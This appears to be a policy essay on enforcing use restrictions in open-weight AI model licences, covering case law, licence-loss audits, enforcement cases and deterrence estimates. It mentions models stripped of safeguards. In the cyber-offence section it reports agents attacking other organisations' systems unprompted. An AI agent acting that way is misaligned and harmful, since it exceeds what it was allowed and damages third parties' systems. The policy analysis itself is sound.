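A court could also order the user to stop. Such an order matters to a company with a product on the market, which could face contempt proceedings if it disobeyed, but it means little to many other defendants. Mitchell notes that a lawsuit can yield only what the wrongdoer has to give, which may be just a promise to stop violating the licence ("cash value nil"), while the provider still has to pay its lawyers.

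Henderson and Lemley also examine other federal laws and find little help in them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office says this does not cover bypassing a model's guardrails. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since the Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's rules is not enough to violate it, and someone who strips the safeguards from downloaded weights already had full access to those weights. Trade secret law does not help either, because the provider has published the weights.

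The victim of a misused model suffers the real loss but is not a party to the licence. An outsider can enforce a US contract only as an intended third-party beneficiary, someone in a group the contract was meant to benefit. OpenRAIL-M does not say whether victims have this right, and the Vizio case raises the same issue for software.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran software under the GPL. It sued in 2021 for the source code and asked for no money. It had not written the software, so it argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce the licence as a third party. Vizio tried to move the case to federal court by arguing preemption, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in 2022. In 2023 the state court allowed the third-party argument to proceed.

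The judge changed her view in December 2025, when she provisionally found a direct contract between Vizio and the group and rejected the third-party argument mainly on procedural grounds, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*. Her February 2026 order left both questions for trial, as Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains. The third-party claim depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was intended to do. The direct claim rests on a television menu that offered the source code on request, and the parties dispute who accepted the offer and when.

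*Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that the judge had already taken a January trial date off her calendar. In June, Torque News reported that the trial had been rescheduled for 10 to 19 August 2026.

Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would help victims of AI misuse only indirectly. A ruling by a California trial court does not bind other courts. The GPL also gives a specific benefit to people who receive the software, which makes a television buyer a plausible beneficiary. But a ban on harassment or malware protects anyone who might be a target, and a court may hesitate to give so large a group the right to sue unless the licence explicitly grants it.

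### A worked example

Suppose that company A releases a model through a click-through page, under a licence with a malware ban and a pass-through clause. B, a small software firm, accepts the terms, fine-tunes the model and posts its version on an open page. C downloads B's version and uses it to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital. Under US law, the possible claims look like this:

| Who sues whom | Basis | What the claimant must show |
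|---|---|---|
| A sues B | Contract | B accepted A's terms and then left them out of its own release |
| A sues C | Copyright | The weights have a human author, and the malware ban is a true condition |
| A sues C | Contract | C agreed to the terms, and the agreement was with A as well as B |
| B sues C | Contract | B's page gave C proper notice of the terms, and C accepted them |
| The hospital sues C | Ordinary civil law | C caused the damage |
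| The hospital sues C | The licence | C is bound by it, and it was meant to benefit victims |

Suppose A releases a model, B publishes its own version without A's licence, and C uses B's version to cause harm. A's easiest claim is against B for omitting the licence, although C did the harm. A court could order B to restore the licence or take its version down, but neither order would affect the copy C already has. If B had attached the licence, A would probably have no claim against B, unless the licence's phrase "require to comply" means that B had to police its users.

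B may then have the best contract claim against C, but it has little reason to pay for a lawsuit over an attack on somebody else's hospital. The hospital has a strong reason to sue, but its strongest claim wouldn't depend on the licence. Any claim against C also requires somebody to identify C.

### Taking the permission back

A provider may also discover a danger that no user has caused. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard open-source licences give the provider no way to withdraw permission. Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model under the Apache licence in 2024 and promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not cancel their right to use it. The RAIL specimen allows termination, but only against users who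 break its terms.

Gagnon and colleagues propose "Modifiable" versions of existing licences. Under these, a provider could add use restrictions, revoke the licence or require everyone to move to a newer version. The provider would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, treat all users alike and give them time to adjust. Distributors would have to pass the notice on.

Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses how people move to prevent accidents at work. If the provider learned that others were using it for mass surveillance, it could ban that use for everyone and allow 30 days to comply. A company that keeps track of its licences would probably obey, which could matter a great deal if the model had a dangerous fault. They admit that licence files alone are unlikely to carry the change to every downstream user. The proposal also depends on the provider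 owning the weights, because if nobody needed permission to use them, withdrawing permission would affect only people bound by contract.

### Europe

EU law similarly requires human authorship. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, and in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does. Henderson and Lemley cite European scholarship that largely shares their conclusion about weights.

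The EU also has a database right, which the United States lacks. It protects substantial investment in a database and requires no creativity, but it probably does not cover model weights. A database consists of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that investment counts only if it goes into collecting existing material, not creating new data. Training creates the weights, so spending on it would probably not count. The right is also reserved for makers based in the EU, which rules out DeepSeek but not Mistral.

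European trade secret law, like US trade secret law, protects only information that its holder keeps secret, so it does not cover published weights.

The two systems differ most on contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade this. The Court of Justice assumed that neither copyright nor the database right covered the data. It held that the EU's database rules therefore did not limit what Ryanair could forbid by contract, although national law still might. This is almost the reverse of the decision against Genius, where a contract failed because it tried to control copying that the website had no right to restrict. A European provider therefore has less reason to fear that copyright law will override its terms. But it still needs an agreement with the person it sues, and consumer law can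 strike out unfair terms, so someone in C's position may escape the terms as easily in Europe as in the United States.

### How strong the case for enforcement is

A provider's lawyer could contest much of this. No rule prevents weights from ever having an author, and the human contribution is greater in the later stages of training, when staff may write model answers and rules of behaviour by hand. The terms can also bind as a contract, without copyright. A company in Chicago that clicked "I agree" and then sold a tool for breaking into computers would face a narrow, clearly worded ban in a circuit that usually enforces such contracts. Henderson and Lemley concede that terms could well be enforceable in a case like this.

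Terms can also influence people without a court ruling. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce, and Mitchell thinks a credible threat can deter surprisingly well. Contracts can prohibit conduct that the US government may not ban, such as much hate speech, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private companies.

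None of this, however, gives a provider much hold over an anonymous attacker with a second-hand copy.

Providers' own conduct suggests that they had doubts too. When Henderson and Lemley published their article in June 2025, they knew of no provider that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term, although there were plenty of suitable cases. Stable Diffusion's terms, for instance, would prohibit the sexual images of real people that many users were making without consent. San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a provider, sued over such images in August 2024, in a case against the owners of websites that used altered open models.

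Henderson and Lemley think this reluctance owes more to legal uncertainty than to cost. Some of the providers are among the world's richest companies, so cost alone does not explain it. AI companies also benefit when terms of use are hard to enforce, because they train their models on websites whose terms often forbid this use. If a provider won a case against a user, it would strengthen those websites' claims against itself, and if it lost, every other provider's terms would look weaker.

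Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Companies write their terms without public oversight and are likely to enforce the ones that protect their business first. Their terms can also deter legitimate researchers without stopping criminals, who can ignore them. The policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids users to remove its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. Henderson and Lemley are also wary of bad regulation, and they oppose restricting or banning open models. They want laws against specific harmful acts and warn policymakers, including those in California who have written licence terms into a statute, not to count on private enforcement.

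## What happens to the terms once the weights are copied

Enforcing a use restriction takes four steps. The terms must reach whoever holds a copy of the weights. The provider must then learn that this person has broken them, connect the breach to someone a court can reach, and impose a penalty that matters to that person. Courts are mostly involved at the end, and enforcement can fail well before then.

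### Whether the terms travel with the weights

Hugging Face's pages are public, so outsiders can check how often distributors attach the licence to the next copy, as a pass-through clause requires. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected the licence information of 2,142,823 model repositories in October 2025. They used the model descriptions and labels to extract 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it.

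A program then searched each licence for use restrictions, roughly by looking for phrases such as "must not" near mentions of harms such as malware or surveillance. The researchers tested the program on 200 common licences that a person and an AI model had already sorted. It found 81 of the 89 restrictive licences and wrongly flagged three others, which is accurate enough for a count of this size.

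The study took 1,916 original models with use restrictions and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. Each fine-tuning, merger or compression counts as one step, so someone who compresses a stranger's fine-tuned version of Llama is two steps away from Meta.

The share of descendants that still show use restrictions halves every 1.31 steps. After *h* steps, the fitted share is 0.5 raised to the power *h*/1.31, if the curve starts at 100% for the original models:

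- after one step, 59%;
- after three steps, 20%;
- after seven steps, 2.5%.

These figures come from a smooth curve that fits the data closely, so the true share at any one step may differ a little.

The curve shows the share of descendants whose public licence information contains use restrictions of some kind, not necessarily those the original provider wrote. It doesn't measure whether people obey them. Xu and colleagues stress that a missing licence doesn't cancel whatever obligations the first licence created. The audit excluded access-restricted repositories, so it may be weak evidence about gated downloads, where users have to accept the terms before they get the file.

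A separate measure in the same study is the share of models for which an outsider could work out from public information whether restrictions apply. An outsider cannot do this if the model has no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors has none, or if it merges models with conflicting terms and too little explanation. The share was 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

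Restrictions appear on 59% of first-generation descendants, though outsiders can settle the status of only 38%. Both figures can be correct because a model can display a restrictive licence and still count as unclear if one of its other parents has no licence. The first figure also includes a model once for each restricted ancestor, while the second includes it only once.

Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share that outsiders can settle first falls below 20% there. The 20% threshold is a choice. A 10% threshold would leave the horizon at the seventh step, while a 40% threshold would move it to the first. The early losses matter more in practice because most descendants are only a few steps from the original.

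Distributors seem to lose the terms mainly by omitting the licence. In a sample of 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent, distributors gave a permissive licence such as MIT to 6.6% of those whose parents' terms conflicted and 4.5% of those whose scored parents all had restrictions. The models' ages may partly explain the difference, and both percentages are much smaller than the losses from missing licences.

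Licence terms persist better in ordinary software. The researchers ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict ones like the GPL. Packages one step from a GPL package averaged 0.53 and those two steps away 0.42, after which the average roughly levelled off. The comparison with models is loose, because the PyPI analysis measures how strict licences are and the model analysis measures whether any restriction is visible. But a package lists the other packages it needs in a file that programs can read, so anyone can look up their licences, while fine-tuned weights contain no such list.

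Hugging Face could require better labels, and Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for models without a recognisable licence. Under one rule, such a model automatically gets the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under another, every model must have a declared status, and the platform treats a model as restricted if its ancestry doesn't determine its status. The table shows the average number of steps before the share of models whose status outsiders can settle falls to 20% or less.

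| Share of unlabelled models the rule reaches | Inherit the strictest terms | Require a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance does so little because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor to copy terms from. A single parent without terms leaves a merged model's terms unclear, even if the other parent's creators chose its licence carefully. A third rule, which copied terms only when all the ancestors' terms matched, performed almost the same.

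The declaration rule does well partly because the simulation counts a model as settled once it has a status, even if that status is wrong. The rule would label some models as restricted although nobody had restricted them. A court might also question whether anyone agreed to restrictions that a website had filled in by default.

When a copy of the weights circulates without its licence, the provider mainly loses the compliance of people who would have followed the terms, since the others would have ignored them anyway.

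### What a provider can see

When a model runs on someone's own computer, the provider learns of a breach only if the user reveals it or someone else comes across the results and recognises the model.

The best-known breach of a ban on military use became public because the users wrote a paper about it. In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built from Meta's Llama 2. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. According to The Japan Times (2024), the tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the team fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military conversations.

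Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) brought the story to a wide public on 1 November 2024, about five months after the researchers published the paper naming their base model. If they had left the name out, or had never published, Meta would probably have had no way of knowing that they had used its model.

A model inside a commercial product is easier to find. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without saying it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An outside developer called Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local machine, read the requests, and saw that the model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views,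 and a Cursor executive confirmed the connection within hours.

This took some luck, because Cursor had blocked that kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. But Moonshot had other evidence. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi* reports that Moonshot's engineers tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to process, and found that it matched Kimi's exactly.

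Breaches of licence terms can be visible on a public host. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. A provider could find altered versions of its own model there with a simple search. It could see who had uploaded them and roughly how often people had downloaded them, but not what anyone then did with them.

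Better provenance marks would help with part of this. Xu and colleagues suggest signed records of a model's origin, licence information embedded in the weights, and a registry where the platform records each new model's ancestors. They say these techniques are still immature. A mark that survived fine-tuning could have shown, without anyone intercepting traffic, that Composer 2 descended from Kimi.

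Like a licence scan, however, a mark identifies the model but not its use. It also helps only when an investigator has access to the weights or the output. Public reports help in some of these cases, and outsiders brought both ChatBIT and Composer 2 to wide attention. But outsiders can report only what they can see, and the most dangerous users have strong reasons to keep their work private.

### From a breach to a defendant

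Even after a provider detects a breach, it has to identify someone to sue. Meta had unusually good records of who had received the first LLaMA model, released on 24 February 2023, because it gave the weights only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous forum.

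Meta knew whom it had approved, but the post did not show which of them, if any, had passed on the files. A different hidden mark in each recipient's copy might have narrowed the search. Providers can use such marks only with gated downloads, because a provider that lets anyone download the files has no list of recipients to check a mark against.

Soon after the leak, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reproduced the statement, and a reader there pointed out that a proposed edit containing the link had been on Meta's own GitHub page for days. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later wrote to Meta that its vetting appeared to have been minimal. They complained that the model had become "available to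 anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

One careless or disloyal recipient was enough to leak the weights. Better vetting would have lowered the odds of this, but every additional researcher who received the file raised them, and researchers were the people Meta wanted to help.

In the ChatBIT case, Meta said that military use broke its terms. It could easily identify the researchers, who had put their names and employers on a paper, but an American court has little hold over staff of a Chinese military academy. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, observes that enforcement of the ban "remains a challenge". *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report republished by the Pakistani newspaper Profit, quotes William Hannas of Georgetown University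 on whether anyone could keep China away from such models: "No, I don't see how you can."

Cursor was a far easier target. It has a known address, investors and customers, and it depends on other companies for its models.

### Penalties that providers have used

The quickest penalty is a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, in which a copyright owner asks a website to remove infringing material. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains why websites usually comply. A single infringement can cost up to $150,000 in damages, but a host that follows the notice procedure isn't liable for what its users upload. The host therefore has a strong reason to remove the material without first deciding whether the claim is right.

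Meta used this procedure in March 2023. Its letter to GitHub, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), named one repository, llama-dl, and stated that all or most of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing. Because of that statement, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, under its rule for networks of more than 100. This took a page of text and did not involve a judge.

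Meta also sent a request to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member writing as osanseviero invited Meta and the page's owner to explain their positions in public. Neither website could remove the BitTorrent copies, and Meta eventually gave up the campaign.

Takedown notices are also poorly suited to enforcing use restrictions, because they target infringing copies. Meta used them against unauthorised distribution. If someone uses a properly licensed copy to write malware, the provider has nothing to ask a website to remove. If copyright turns out not to protect weights, a copyright complaint about distribution would also fail, although many hosts would probably keep complying until a court ruled that weights were unprotected.

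A provider can also end the user's licence. According to the compliance website ConductAtlas, Meta may terminate the Llama licence for any breach, after which the user must delete all Llama materials. A company that has built Llama into a product could need months to rebuild it. But Meta can't check whether someone has deleted a file, so the rule mostly constrains people who expect an audit or a lawsuit.

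The known case closest to a penalty for breaking a safety term involves Heretic, a small free-software project. Hugging Face users attach its name to models whose safeguards someone has removed. A firm acting for Meta sent the project a legal notice, and the project took down its versions of Llama. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project's leader, who signs as "Chief Heretic", declared that the project was "recanting". The project then set up a copy of its site in Germany and announced work on ways to distribute models without depending on any single host.

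Meta's specific legal claims against Heretic have not been fully disclosed, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. The notice may be the first enforcement of a safety clause, since Llama's policy has forbidden the removal of safety measures, but it could also have rested on copyright, the trademark or some other licence term. It affected only the project's own pages, not anything that others had already downloaded.

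Henderson and Lemley's finding still seems to hold in December 2026. No provider appears to have sued anyone for breaking a safety term, and nobody has reported a lawsuit over the Heretic notice. The record probably understates how much enforcement happens among businesses, because some disputes may have ended in private letters, and a company that quietly drops a forbidden feature after a warning leaves no public trace.

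Meta has tried more publicly than any other provider to enforce its licence terms, but it no longer attaches them to every open model. It released its newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in September 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta may have had purely commercial reasons for the change.

Commercial pressure has worked better than the law. Moonshot's engineers publicly asked Cursor whether it had complied with Kimi's licence. The licence Moonshot introduced with Kimi K2, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), requires a product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. BestHub reasons that Cursor must have passed the threshold because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but a valuation alone doesn't establish monthly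 revenue.

The dispute ended within days. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, under an authorised commercial arrangement. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that "it was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement, and the company promised to name its base model next time.

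All four steps worked here without anyone going to court. But the clause was about crediting the model, and Cursor cared about its reputation with customers and developers. The embarrassment harmed it more than any likely damages would have. The case is evidence that licence terms can help companies deal fairly with each other, but it offers little evidence about dangerous uses.

### Where public law has acted

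People have used open image generators to make a great deal of sexual abuse material, and public authorities, rather than providers, have taken legal action over it. San Francisco sued the owners of "undressing" websites, and in May 2024 US federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. The model's licence prohibited harm to minors, but the charges rested on federal obscenity law and would have been the same without any licence.

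A criminal statute applies even to someone who downloaded an unlabelled copy four generations from the original, and prosecutors do not have to show that the person agreed to the licence. They can obtain search warrants and order websites to hand over account records, which gives them a much better chance of identifying an anonymous user. The penalty is prison, which deters people who have no assets or commercial reputation to protect.

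Detection remains difficult, even for the police. The Wisconsin man came to their attention through messages on his Instagram account, after he shared the images and a company that watches for such material reported him. If he had kept them on his own computer, the investigation might never have begun.

Congress addressed distribution more directly in the Take It Down Act of 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can make this request without knowing which model produced the image or who holds its licence. The Act thus gives the person harmed a power similar to the one Meta had over copies of LLaMA through copyright notices.

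Image abuse is easier to enforce against in one way, because the victim often sees the result. Victims of a cyberattack also know something has happened, but usually not which model the attackers used, if any. With a biological weapon, outsiders may notice nothing until it is too late. So the success of public law against abusive images only partly carries over to systemic risks, although the advantages of warrants and criminal penalties still apply.

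### The companies in between

To get or run a large model, most people download it from a hub such as Hugging Face, rent computers from a cloud company, or use an app that someone else has built. Each of these companies can refuse service under its own rules, whether or not the provider's licence would hold up in court. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the competition policy blog Truth on the Market, argues in general terms that the firms that provide access to models are often "best positioned" to deal with misuse.

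A hub can see and delete any model on its site. It can also require a licence label, as in the simulations above, or hide models that lack one. But Hugging Face has used these powers sparingly against models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left thousands of others up, which raises questions about how it applies its content policy. One legitimate reason for caution is that security researchers use such models to test defences. Breaches of Amazon's licence for Ergo were on the site the day after its release, so anyone who wants a licence enforced there has to ask repeatedly.

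A hub mainly controls how easy a model is to get. Removing a popular model from the first page of search results will stop many casual users, and the rest will need a link from somewhere else. A determined group can find one, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Cloud companies have more control over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, by Willison's account, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to run it must rent specialised machines or buy access from a hosting company. A hosting company sees its customers' requests and can filter them, much as the provider of a hosted model would. A company that only rents out machines sees less, but it knows who pays the bill and can cut off a customer after a complaint.

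This makes some of the commercial clauses described earlier unexpectedly useful. Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot require certain hosting companies to sign a separate contract, presumably to get a share of the revenue, but the contract also gives the provider a direct relationship with a company that can see users. A provider could require that company to check its customers, keep records and report serious misuse. A breach would be a dispute between two identifiable businesses, the kind of case in which contract law works best. An attacker can still use a host that has signed no such contract, or buy machines. As models of a given ability become smaller and cheaper, this form of control weakens too.

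Legislation could extend these checks to every cloud company. In 2024, the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who train certain powerful models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal never took effect, and the executive order behind it has since been revoked.

App stores have less control. Apple or Google can remove an app that generates fake nudes from photographs of people, and most phone users will then not find it. But the store reviews the app and usually doesn't know which model it uses, since the model may run on a server elsewhere. The same service can also move to an ordinary website. App stores therefore help against products that need a mass audience, which include many image-abuse tools but few weapons projects.

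Governments can go further with export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal regulations on the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a Lawfare analysis of 29 September, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, the places that access still has to pass through.

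Khawam opens with a hosted model, where the provider is an obvious chokepoint. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions, and access returned on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council. The order cut off many lawful customers, but it did stop access. A similar letter to Moonshot or Meta could not have stopped access to weights they had already published.

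The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government abandoned a few months later, covered the weights of closed models trained with the most computing power but exempted published weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that such rules focus on creating models, although fine-tuning an existing model for a specialised purpose, including a military one, can cost as little as $200. This is a fair objection, but someone who fine-tunes a model still needs a capable one to start with and a machine to run it on, so controls on advanced chips and rented computing power can slow large-scale use even when the weights are free.

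A government could instead require providers to get an export licence before publishing the weights. Just Security warns that controls on open models would oblige developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access in its current form. The controls would also do little to stop domestic misuse, such as attacks by a local ransomware gang, because they apply only to exports.

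According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the US government was reportedly considering in September 2026 whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations, and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A business like Fireworks AI would respond to that liability much faster than to a clause in Moonshot's licence. But the liability would first affect lawful customers such as Cursor, while anyone who had already downloaded Kimi to their own servers could continue to use it.

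## How much risk the terms can remove

A licence that cannot stop an anonymous attacker may still prevent some harm by companies and careless hobbyists. How much it prevents depends on who would cause the harm and how many of them the licence would stop.

### Dividing the harm among groups

Take one kind of harm, such as fraud, and estimate how much of it people would cause with a model whose licence had no use restrictions. Divide this expected harm among groups of downstream users, and call group *i*'s share w(i). The group's compliance rate, c(i), is the share of its would-be harmful use that the licence prevents. To find the share of the harm that the licence removes, multiply each group's share by its compliance rate and add up the results:

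share removed = Σ w(i) × c(i)

The compliance rate excludes people who would never have done anything harmful, because their compliance doesn't reduce risk. For example, a dentist with no interest in nerve agents obeys a ban on chemical weapons, but would not have made them without the ban.

The table works through two cases. All the shares and compliance rates in it are invented.

| Group | Compliance rate | Share of everyday misuse | Removed by the licence | Share of harm from mass-casualty attacks | Removed by the licence |
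|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 90% | 30% | 27% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Careless individuals | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Determined attackers | 2% | 50% | 1% | 95% | 1.9% |
| All groups | | 100% | 36% | 100% | 4.9% |

The licence and compliance rates are the same in both cases. The share of harm the licence prevents falls from 36% to about 5% only because determined attackers account for nearly all the harm in the second case.

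Better enforcement against companies and careless individuals would barely change how much mass-casualty risk the licence removes. If both groups complied perfectly, the licence would remove 6.9% of that risk, compared with 51% of everyday misuse. If neither group's behaviour changed, the licence would have to stop about half of the determined attackers to remove half of the mass-casualty risk.

Even 5% may be too high, because the formula assumes that each prevented use would have done the average amount of harm for its group. The attackers a licence deters are probably the least committed, and perhaps the least competent, so stopping 2% of attackers may prevent less than 2% of the harm they do as a group.

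### Why a licence deters companies more than criminals

In the standard economic account of deterrence, people don't commit an offence when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, times the chance that detection leads to a sanction, times the size of the sanction.

Suppose a software company could earn $200,000 from a feature that its model's licence forbids. It sees a 30% chance that the provider will find out and a 50% chance that a sanction will follow. The sanction would cost it $5 million in legal fees, lost customers and the work of moving to another model. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $750,000, so the company drops the feature. (These numbers are invented too.)

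Suppose a ransomware gang hopes to make $1 million. Its members think they have a 5% chance of going to prison, and they would pay $10 million to avoid prison. Criminal law therefore already imposes an expected penalty of $500,000, which doesn't deter them. The provider will probably learn who they are only if the police catch them first. If the provider then has a 20% chance of suing and winning $100,000, the licence adds 0.05 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $1,000, to the expected penalty. This 0.2% increase would deter only a gang that was already very close to calling off the attack.

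Real licences probably deter even less than these examples suggest, since providers seldom detect breaches and have hardly ever punished one. The threat of a lawsuit also gives some attackers no reason to hold back, such as a terrorist who expects to die in the attack or a military laboratory protected by its government.

A careless individual who has never read the licence doesn't know there is a penalty for breaking it, so a larger penalty won't deter them. A plain warning on the download page could influence such people more than the threat of damages, provided they read it.

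### Malicious users and ordinary deployers

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, separates deliberate misuse from reckless use by misguided or uninformed people. It recommends product-safety rules for reckless use. For deliberate misuse, it also suggests defences outside the model, such as security protocols in biological laboratories. The EU's Code of Practice lists four systemic risks, and the same distinction helps show which of them licence terms could reduce.

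**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm** comes closest to the mass-casualty case in the table. Nearly all the deliberate harm would come from people who already intend to commit a very serious crime. The Code also covers accidents, where terms have a small role. A licence could require a drug company to keep the filters on its research assistant and to report any dangerous output.

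**Cyber offence** risk also comes mostly from criminals and hostile states. But a company can now give a model tools and network access and let it work unattended, and such an agent may attack other people's systems without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. A licence could require companies to confine agents during tests and log the agents' actions.

The effect of licence terms on **harmful manipulation** depends on who uses the model. A foreign intelligence service will ignore a ban on disinformation, but an advertising agency or a company that sells AI companions can be sued and could lose clients, so it has reason to comply. Terms could require these businesses to label automated accounts and to avoid certain persuasive techniques.

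Terms can help most with **loss of control**, because the people running the model may not intend harm. A licence could require them to supervise the model, keep a working way to shut it down, install corrected versions and report incidents. Suppose companies account for 60% of this risk, careless individuals for 30% and determined attackers for 10%. At the compliance rates in the table, the licence would remove 66% of the risk. If such supervision prevented only half of the incidents at organisations that provide it, the figure would fall to 33%.

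That estimate is also invented, and it may be too optimistic for the worst cases. A single deployment could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether ordinary supervision would contain a model capable of causing one. Still, the estimate suggests that providers have put their effort in the wrong place. McDuff and colleagues' 2024 inventory of use restrictions has no clause on loss of control. Amazon's terms for Ergo come closest to including one, but they require human oversight only for certain sensitive decisions.

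### Whether people read the terms

Nobody appears to have measured how much harmful use a model licence prevents. A researcher would have to compare misuse of similar models with and without the terms, but researchers cannot see most misuse. The available evidence addresses related questions, the first of which is whether users know what they have agreed to.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small part. In a later survey reported by Fortune (2016), 74% of participants skipped a website's privacy policy entirely, and 98% missed "gotcha" clauses in its terms of service.

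These studies looked at ordinary consumers, and a programmer choosing a model for a product may read the terms more carefully. Most people who skip a clause banning malware will also never write any. The findings matter more for duties that a user would not guess, such as installing updates or reporting incidents, because someone who hasn't read those terms will comply with them only by accident.

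### Whether developers carry out simple duties

Open-source licences provide a test of such duties. Even the permissive MIT, Apache and BSD licences require people who pass on a copy to include the licence text and the copyright notice, which takes a minute and costs nothing.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for both items in 4,077 Hugging Face models that carried one of these three licence labels, and found them in only 3.2%. Among 16,408 GitHub applications under the same licences, 74.2% had both. Large organisations on Hugging Face did no better than others, with both items present in 1.5% of the models and datasets from the major ones in the sample.

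Some of this is untidiness rather than non-compliance, because a developer who leaves the licence text out of an original model has not broken a promise. A second test in the same study, which comes closer to measuring compliance, found that only 5.75% of applications kept the notice when the model they used included the full licence text and notice.

An earlier audit found even lower compliance with restrictive terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 362,424 links between a model and an application that used it, and judged that 35.5% broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with use restrictions, and the developer had released the application under a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

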